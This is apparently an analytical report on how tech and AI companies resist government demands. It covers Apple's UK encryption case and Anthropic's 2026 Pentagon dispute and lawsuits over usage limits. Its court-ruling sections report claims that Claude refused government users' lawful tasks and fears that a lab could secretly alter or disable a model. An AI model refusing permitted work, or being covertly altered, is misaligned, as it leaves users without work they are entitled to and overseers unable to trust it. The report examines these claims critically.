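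The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first case because circumstances had changed, without ruling on whether the notice was legal (Figueiredo, 2026, *Apple revives UK encryption fight with second legal challenge*). Apple filed a second case in July 2026. On November 19, the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2026). The government had argued that confirming it would damage national security, but the judges concluded that official sources had already briefed newspapers about it with authorization, so confirmation would tell Britain's enemies almost nothing new. According to Keenan and Basri, this was the first time a British court had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

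The contents of the notice are still secret. The tribunal expects to hear the main case in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the law lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice intrudes on privacy more than its purpose requires. The government answers that Apple has helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A spokesperson added that elected governments and judges, not company boardrooms, must make decisions about public safety.

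### Withdrawing a feature

Apple withdrew the setting instead of building the access that Britain had reportedly demanded or openly defying the notice. Martin's view that Apple effectively complied is doubtful for the first notice, because Apple kept offering the setting everywhere else, but more plausible for the second, if that notice covers only British users. Even so, people in Britain who had already turned the setting on still had it in November 2026, and Apple had set no deadline for them to give it up.

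British users lost protection as a result, before any judge had decided whether the notice was lawful. Apple can now read the backups of anyone who could not turn the setting on, so the police can obtain those backups with a warrant, and a hacker who got deep enough into Apple's systems could perhaps read them too.

Secretly building access would have been worse in one respect, because people would have gone on trusting a setting that no longer protected them. Since Apple withdrew the setting openly, everyone in Britain could see that it was gone, and some could move their most sensitive files elsewhere. The withdrawal also left users in other countries protected, and Apple can restore the setting in Britain if it wins.

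Suppose an AI lab offers business customers the option of having no record kept of their conversations, and a government secretly orders it to keep copies. Like Apple, the lab could stop selling the option in that country instead of continuing to advertise a promise it was breaking. It would first have to check that the law allows the withdrawal. The British ban on changes during a review did not stop Apple, because withdrawing the setting increased its ability to help the government.

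### Testing the technical objection

In July 2015 fifteen computer scientists, including Harold Abelson, Ronald Rivest and Whitfield Diffie, published *Keys Under Doormats*, the best-known technical case against guaranteed government access. They gave three reasons. First, good systems now delete their keys after use so that a thief who steals one cannot read old messages, and guaranteed access would require keeping those keys. Second, access features make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Third, whoever holds the access keys becomes an obvious target.

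An earlier case supported the third reason. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders broke into Vodafone's network in Greece and turned on wiretapping functions built into its switches. They listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

The Salt Typhoon intrusions were much larger. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China had broken into American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have had access for months to the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in November that the hackers had copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. CISA later advised officials and other likely targets to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

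Salt Typhoon supports the argument about targets, because wiretap systems that CALEA requires for American investigators apparently became useful to a foreign intelligence service. But the hackers also stole ordinary call records, and no public evidence shows that they got in through the wiretap systems. They could still have hacked a phone company that had no such systems. The episode is also weak evidence against a program that Apple would have kept at its headquarters and tied to one phone. It is much better evidence against a permanent capability of the kind Britain reportedly wants.

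Encryption has also kept police from evidence in serious cases. In April 2015 someone shot Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, at her home in Louisiana. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone, but investigators could not unlock the phone. Comey told senators that one of the two men who attacked an event in Garland, Texas, in May 2015 had exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a terrorist overseas that morning, and that the FBI still could not read them. A vendor's method for unlocking phones does not help when the messages are gone or the phone is abroad.

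Delays in unlocking a phone can also harm an investigation. After a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Florida in December 2019, the FBI needed about four months to get into his two iPhones without Apple's help. It found that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda for years. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, said the delay had given suspects time to agree on their stories and destroy evidence.

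The total number of such cases is less certain. Wray repeatedly said that the FBI had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in a single year. In 2018 the bureau admitted that it had counted some devices more than once, and The Washington Post reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spy agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat. The encryption would stay intact, and no one would have to store a master key. Critics replied that the company would have to build software that hides a participant from its own users, and that anyone who gained control of that software could listen in too. The proposal removes the danger of a stolen master key, but the access system could still be misused.

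The evidence therefore supports Apple's objection to standing access to a whole service more strongly than its objection to accessing a single phone. It does not show that the losses to investigators are small, and a company that makes this objection should admit that some crimes will be harder to solve.

### What worked in Apple's favor

The 2016 order required work from Apple's engineers as well as the company's signature. The New York Times reported that some of them were discussing whether to refuse the work or resign. A lab would have the same kind of leverage if it were ordered to retrain a model, but almost none if it were told to delete a contract term, because that requires no engineering work.

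Outside experts could also check Apple's claims, because they knew how iPhones verify software and needed no secret evidence to explain what the order would require. In the Fable 5 dispute, few outsiders could check either side's claims. Apple could even quote Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and CIA, who said that America was safer with unbreakable encryption.

Public support for Apple was mixed. In February 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, with a differently worded question, found 46% on Apple's side and 35% against. Most of the technology industry supported Apple, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, which filed briefs in its favor. In Britain, Apple could not openly ask for such help. US legislators Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson wrote to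 the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

Apple was rich enough to hire excellent lawyers and to give up a feature in a large market. Its wealth might not have been enough if Pym had confirmed her order and begun fining the company. Yahoo was also rich, but it complied before the doubling fines could start.

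The American case ended when the FBI found another way into the phone. Apple avoided a precedent and the FBI got its data, so neither side had to concede. Britain has no equally easy alternative. Its police can hack individual devices with a warrant, but that takes far more effort than asking Apple for a backup.

A lab can look for an alternative itself, since it cannot count on a vendor to offer one the day before a hearing. If a safeguard blocks an agency's legitimate work and the agency wants it weakened for everyone, the lab can instead offer separate access to a small group of vetted users, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity defenders with Mythos 5. This would not satisfy an agency that wants to read other people's conversations.

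## How Anthropic refused to drop its use restrictions

Apple fought an order to write new software, whereas Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over two limits in the terms for models the military was already using. The Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude, but Trump and Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole federal government and every military contractor. Anthropic estimated that this could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

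### What the Pentagon had already accepted

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access, through other contractors' platforms, to Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The terms of use banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans from the start. With those bans in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

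The Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses" that September, while the two sides were discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Anthropic was willing to drop most of its other restrictions, but it would not give up the two bans. In December it proposed contract changes that would have let the military use Claude widely for cyber and missile defense, according to NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*.

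After Hegseth's January 9 memorandum on "any lawful use" clauses, Michael could hardly grant Anthropic an exception without Hegseth's approval. The section on these clauses had a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". But the memorandum allowed until early July to change contracts, and Hegseth himself chose the February deadline.

### The case for keeping the two limits

Amodei and Michael argued by email from December 4 to March 4 and traded draft contract language. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude makes mistakes, and that a targeting mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He did not object to the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses, but he wrote that a fully autonomous weapon could not be relied on to show the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the guardrails it would need did not yet exist. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to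 make such systems more reliable, but by his account the Pentagon did not accept.

Besides arguing that the law had not foreseen AI, he objected to surveillance on technical grounds, warning that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An analyst asking a lawful question about one person could therefore get an answer that revealed information about many others.

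In an email on January 15, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic had proposed the limits because it knew how the models fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's operations. He also said he knew of no operation that the limits had obstructed. This gave the Pentagon a good reason to tolerate the limits, but it also meant Anthropic could not point to any harm they had prevented.

### The case for "all lawful uses"

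Fortune (2026) quoted Michael as arguing that no company should sell AI to the military and then forbid military work. The Pentagon already had to obey the laws on surveillance and war, regardless of Anthropic's policy. Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. A senior defense official added that humans would stay involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

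One official explained why the Pentagon would not sign a promise to avoid the two uses, even if it planned neither: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). It was not always clear what the limits covered. If Claude picks targets and an officer has three seconds to approve each one, lawyers could argue for weeks about whether that is autonomous warfare, and a commander can't wait that long.

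Hegseth and Michael called the restrictions a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that it could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut it off, so it had no way to veto an operation. Anthropic did lack the technical means to block one, but military lawyers would presumably have treated a signed ban as binding, so the restrictions could still have held back a commander.

The Pentagon also worried about how much it depended on one supplier. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes defense leaders realizing how indispensable Anthropic had become and what they risked if they lost access. Claude was then one of very few models available for classified work. A buyer with so few alternatives has reason to fear a supplier with strong views about how its customers behave, even if that supplier has never interrupted service.

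Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, told The Washington Post that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable vendor and that Anthropic feared misuse of its technology. Both concerns were about things that had not yet happened.

### The missile question and the raid in Venezuela

The Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto was a conversation that the company disputes. Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles flying toward the United States. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Albergotti reported that the exchange took place in early December and concerned hypersonic missiles, while a defense official told The Washington Post that it took place at a January meeting and concerned an intercontinental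 missile. The official summed up Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out".

Michael later gave a version of the missile story in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. Anthropic called the missile story "patently false" and said that every draft it proposed had allowed missile defense.

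The conflicting dates don't prove that anyone lied, since officials may have been retelling one conversation from memory. Written drafts are better evidence of what Anthropic wanted, and the California court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, the two accounts may differ less than they seem to. If Anthropic's leaders said they would consider exceptions on request, they may have meant to sound flexible, while Michael could have heard that an executive in San Francisco would decide while missiles were in the air. A written exception for missile defense addresses that worry better than an offer to take a phone call, which adds to it.

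The second incident followed the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a defense contractor that supplies Claude to the military, about the model's role in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed any concern.

Michael apparently had this episode in mind when he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use that their existing terms clearly allowed. The court record does not show what the employee wanted to know, and Michael did not cite any step Anthropic took to stop the operation. Before the February deadline, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use of Claude. By then, officials could already point to an Anthropic employee who had asked about an operation after it happened.

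### From the ultimatum to the designations

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then set a deadline of about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, and threatened Anthropic with either a supply-chain designation or an order under the Defense Production Act.

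Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Officials wanted to use the Act to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs, which they would not ask of a company they suspected of sabotage. The contradiction therefore remains even if, as the Pentagon could answer, a product may be valuable while its supplier is unreliable. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since each gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. One official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking only because "we need them and we need them now".

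On Thursday, February 26, Parnell repeated the demand on X. That evening, Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". Michael then accused Amodei on X of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the military himself.

The two sides kept negotiating on Friday. That afternoon Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use its AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, which could include search histories, location records and card payments, according to passages from The Atlantic reproduced in Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon*. Anthropic refused, and the deal collapsed. The account seems to come from the company's side. If it is right, the two sides meant different things by mass surveillance. The Pentagon could sincerely deny planning any while intending to search lawfully obtained data, which Amodei had objected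 to.

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that Anthropic had "delivered a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

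The paperwork came afterward, with Michael's four-page risk memo dated March 2 and Hegseth's formal determinations under the two supply-chain statutes dated March 3. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Hegseth's letter arrived later that day. On March 5, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei was negotiating with the Pentagon again.

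The California court found this hard to reconcile with a memo in which Michael had just called Anthropic a hostile party. Officials may have drafted the designation in case the talks failed, but Hegseth had already signed it when Michael sent the email. The court thought the Pentagon might well have made a deal quietly once it had punished the company in public.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

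Agencies began cutting off Anthropic before the formal designations. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended access to Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The State Department told staff in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Within days, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had also cut off access, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal had sent stop-work orders. The Pentagon cancelled the $200 million agreement.

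Businesses with no military work also became nervous. Anthropic told the court that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with the company. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

Anthropic forecast that if all the measures stayed in place, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". By that estimate, the penalties could cost at least ten times the disputed contract's maximum value. A lab that budgets only for losing the contract can therefore badly underestimate what refusing a powerful customer may cost.

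The forecast deserves some caution because Anthropic made it for a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, and assumed that every measure would last. The California court blocked most of the measures on March 26, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right.

The dispute also brought Anthropic attention, including the App Store ranking that Amodei boasted about. Government lawyers cited April and June news reports of the company's growing revenue as evidence that the designation had not hurt its reputation. The judge gave the reports little weight because they described a period after the injunction. They also don't distinguish customers who admired the refusal from those who wanted better models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the stance won support from Anthropic's employees and could help it recruit idealistic engineers. Anthropic probably gained something from the dispute,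 but how much is unknown.

Anthropic's next model, Mythos, limited the damage more clearly, because officials were willing to work with the company when it had something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos to outside organizations in April. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News outlets reported around that time that the NSA and NASA were starting to use the model, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department and NASA had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services only weeks earlier.

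The rest of the Pentagon kept moving away from Anthropic, and by September 10 it had taken 90% of its classified AI work off the company's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), about a month after Hegseth's six-month deadline. During those months, the military relied on a company it had formally called a security risk for some of its most sensitive work.

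### Which choices raised or lowered the cost

In private, Anthropic conceded most of what officials wanted, and the California court described the emails as consistently respectful. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The offer did not prevent the penalties, but it made them harder to justify because it weakened the claim that the company might abandon troops in the middle of an operation. The judge later cited the offer as a reason to doubt that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" anyone in the negotiations.

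Speaking publicly made the consequences worse for Anthropic. During the talks, Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the same subjects with The New York Times on February 12. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Government lawyers later argued that the Pentagon would have reached the same conclusion if the company had refused in silence. The judge did not believe them, partly because nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. If the judge was right, Anthropic might have lost only the contract if it had refused quietly.

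But Anthropic could not have kept the dispute quiet by itself. By February 15, a senior official had told Axios that the Pentagon was considering cutting ties, and Parnell posted the demand before Amodei published his refusal. Going public also helped Anthropic, because Hegseth and Trump answered with insults that its lawyers could quote in court. A company cannot count on officials to provide such evidence, because they can punish a supplier without explanation, as Nacchio found when he claimed that Qwest had lost secret contracts.

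Amodei's memo to employees on February 27 was a more avoidable mistake. In it he called the safety terms of OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "straight up lies". He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. The Information, a technology news site, published an account of the memo on March 4, the same day Michael wrote that a deal was close.

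The leak came too late to cause the March 3 designation. But Michael cited the article in a court declaration two weeks later, and the leak can't have made the remaining talks easier. An executive in such a dispute should assume that the other side will read anything they send to the whole staff.

Some of the hostility predated the contract dispute. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, and in January Amodei compared the administration's policy on selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The company had also tried to improve relations. It spent $3.1 million on lobbying over the past year, and in February it named Chris Liddell, who served in Trump's first White House, to its board. Steven Feldstein, who studies military AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the clash "as much of a political fight as a military use issue".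 If Feldstein is right, better contract language might not have resolved it. But in his March 4 email, Michael seemed to think that wording could settle the dispute.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said at the time that the Pentagon should simply cancel the contract. Anthropic could have proposed that itself and set a date to leave, before Hegseth set a deadline. It would have lost the customer, as it did anyway, but Hegseth would have had less reason to make an example of it. Anthropic kept negotiating because it wanted to continue supplying the military, and until the last afternoon it had some reason to think it could.

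The two sides had announced no new agreement by mid-October 2026, and none seems to have followed by early December. Anthropic was still fighting the remaining exclusion. After losing in Washington in September, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

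## What the courts decided about the penalties on Anthropic

Anthropic's two lawsuits over the penalties produced opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that officials had illegally punished the company for criticizing them, and she blocked most of the penalties. In Washington, a divided federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, held that the Pentagon had good reason to exclude Claude as a security risk. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

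### Two lawsuits

Hegseth had used two supply-chain statutes, sections 3252 and 4713. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit review exclusions under section 4713. Anthropic had to challenge everything else in an ordinary trial court, including Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under section 3252.

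Lin ruled first, granting a preliminary injunction against all three of those measures on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. She delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could appeal, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

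On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. Civilian agencies could use Claude again, but contractors still could not use it on defense contracts, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The court did agree to expedite the case, and heard arguments on May 19.

At that hearing Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The headline of Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) suggested that the court leaned toward the government, and both accounts were right about part of the panel.

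Lin meanwhile refused to pause the California case, Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reported in April. She held no trial because both sides agreed that she could decide on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the July 30 hearing for the legal site Lawfare. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim and made the block permanent. Anthropic had barely developed its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling every agency to drop Claude, so she rejected it. The government asked for another seven-day delay, but this time she refused because it had obeyed her first injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

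On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. A majority of the court's active judges must approve the request, and they had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse thought they would probably approve it, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

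The government had 60 days to appeal Lin's August ruling, and it is unclear whether it did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the California case as closed.

### Which penalties remain

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Blocked; the government concedes that no statute authorized it |
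| Section 3252 designation | Kept Anthropic out of the Pentagon's national security systems | Blocked |
| Section 4713 exclusion | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, including contractors' work for it | In force |
| Ordinary decisions to buy from someone else | Cost Anthropic the customer | Lawful |

Lin blocked Hegseth's ban even though government lawyers told her to ignore it. They argued that he could not have meant what he posted because he plainly lacked the power to order it. Lin replied that a defense secretary can enforce such a ban quietly by denying new contracts to companies that disregard it. The government had also refused to agree to an injunction against the ban, which made its assurances harder to trust.

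The surviving exclusion matters to Anthropic's customers. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defense companies. Government lawyers assured Lin that contractors could keep using Claude in some ways, but those assurances concerned only section 3252, as the law firm Wiley recorded in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors cannot assume that the assurances also apply to section 4713.

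### Criticism of the government or refusal of a contract term

The government may choose its contractors, but it generally may not punish them for what they say. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler in Kansas lost his county contract after criticizing the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors much as it protects public employees. Under the Pickering test, named after an earlier case about a teacher, judges weigh the contractor's interest in speaking against the government's interest in getting its work done. The justices did not decide whether a company seeking its first government contract has the same protection.

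A contractor that alleges retaliation has to show that it spoke about a matter of public concern, that officials treated it harshly enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the treatment. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

Lin thought the Pickering test gave the government too much leeway in this case. Unlike cancelling a contract, which any customer can do, forbidding private companies to deal with each other takes government power, so she held the government to the stricter standard that applies when it regulates the public. She added that Anthropic would have won under the Pickering test too, because a ban covering every agency went far beyond what any risk to military systems could justify.

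Government lawyers argued that the case involved a disagreement over terms, not speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had also explained its refusal in public, and that limits on the government's use of AI are a matter of public concern. She based her finding about the government's motive on Trump's and Hegseth's posts and Michael's complaints about the press.

The government's lawyers made their defense harder when they wrote in one filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, whatever the contract permitted. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms, which would mean that the refusal alone did not cause them. Lin also found no mention of distrust in the record until the dispute became public, which weakens any reply the government could make that the refusal caused its distrust.

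Katsas and Rao held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic only for refusing an essential contract term, not for favoring more regulation of AI. Michael's memo gives this view some support. Of the four things he said had raised the risk, only one was Anthropic's conduct in the press. The others were its restrictive terms, the approval role it had supposedly demanded, and its question about a military operation.

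The courts were partly judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin also considered why a housing regulator and the State Department had dropped Claude within hours of a presidential post. Her finding of retaliation is hard to dispute for those agencies, whose work had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit majority's explanation is more plausible for the Pentagon, which might have shut out a supplier that rejected an essential term even if the supplier had said nothing publicly. But the courts still disagree in part, because Lin also found the section 3252 designation retaliatory, and it rested on the same memo as the exclusion.

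Anthropic succeeded in California in large part because officials had attacked it so openly. Lin had to distinguish the case from an earlier 2026 decision, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a union's retaliation claim. The hostile remarks in that case appeared only in talking points issued with the executive order, not in the order itself. If Hegseth had signed a dry memorandum about unacceptable contract terms and posted nothing, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

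Lin also worried about how far the government's argument might reach. At the July hearing she asked whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop a company from criticizing the president. The government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

### What the Pentagon had reason to fear

Lin found no evidence for the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. By then the government had shifted to arguing that the company might poison a future version of the model. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government did not claim to have found anything malicious in its audit of the Anthropic technology it already had. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company.

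Katsas and Rao were concerned about the limits Anthropic openly trains into its models before delivering them. According to their opinion, Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and it trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. They found that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The dispute over an overseas military operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as it needed.

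The courts interpreted the same incidents very differently. The refusals presumably include those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and that nothing suggested it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. On the overseas operation, she relied on Amodei's assurance to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

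Lin is more persuasive about sabotage, since the government could not explain how it would happen or why Anthropic would attempt it. The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable, because an officer whose model refuses an urgent task is in trouble even if its maker meant well. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, made a similar criticism in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), writing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

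But the majority's evidence does not fit the dispute very well. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up two contract clauses, and deleting them would not have changed how Claude was trained. If the Pentagon's real worry was trained refusals, it could have tested for them. It already tests each model with prompts that imitate its own work, and those tests should reveal many of the tasks Claude declines.

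### Whether a security risk requires hostile intent

Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously insert unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had spies and saboteurs in mind. The majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the words, reading "manipulate" as skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a lab that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates the product to deny one of its uses. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

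Henderson devoted her whole dissent to this question. She used the same rules of interpretation and the law's legislative history to conclude that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon in writing which uses it would not allow.

She also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable on the use of its product would immediately become "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Nearly all commercial software comes with a license that restricts its use, so a great many suppliers could fall within that definition.

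The statute's wording partly supports both sides. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts and wrote "any person" where section 3252 has "an adversary", and both choices favor the majority. But "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and readers normally take such a phrase to cover similar acts, which supports Henderson's reading. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority's reliance on a dictionary because Congress's own discussions of the law point to a narrower set of threats. Henderson's reading seems stronger, mainly because the majority's is hard to limit.

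Lin read section 3252 much as Henderson read section 4713. She held that it applies to covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms. The two statutes are worded differently, so both courts could be right about the one each interpreted. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's view, it could strike down the exclusion without deciding whether the Pentagon also violated the First Amendment. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

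### Whether the Pentagon owed Anthropic notice

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must usually give a person notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a legal right. A damaging official label triggers this protection if it comes with the loss of a legal right, but harm to reputation alone does not. Lin found that the designation branded Anthropic an adversary and took away its right to compete for government work.

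She thought notice would have mattered because Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to models on military networks, correcting the central mistake in Michael's memo before Hegseth relied on it. She saw no emergency that justified skipping notice. She also cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that Hesai should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence before the government listed it as a Chinese military company.

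The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon notified Anthropic after excluding it, which Section 4713 allows in urgent cases. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair opportunity to object.

"Promptly" overstates how fast the Pentagon acted. Anthropic received a letter on March 4 but did not receive the formal determination until March 19, after it had already sued, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows that the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider reached the company only around June 4, and the exclusion stayed in place. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months also weakens the claim of urgency. The Pentagon could answer that replacing a model takes time, and that it urgently needed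 to stop contractors from building Claude into more systems.

Lin found further procedural errors that the Pentagon conceded but called harmless. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment that should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that discussed none. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Lin concluded that officials had decided first and written the justification afterward.

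### What a lab can expect from suing

A lab with strong evidence can get a court order quickly, at least from a trial judge. Lin's first injunction took effect less than four weeks after Anthropic sued, soon enough to protect most of the company's business with civilian agencies and with contractors' commercial operations. Her final ruling took almost six months.

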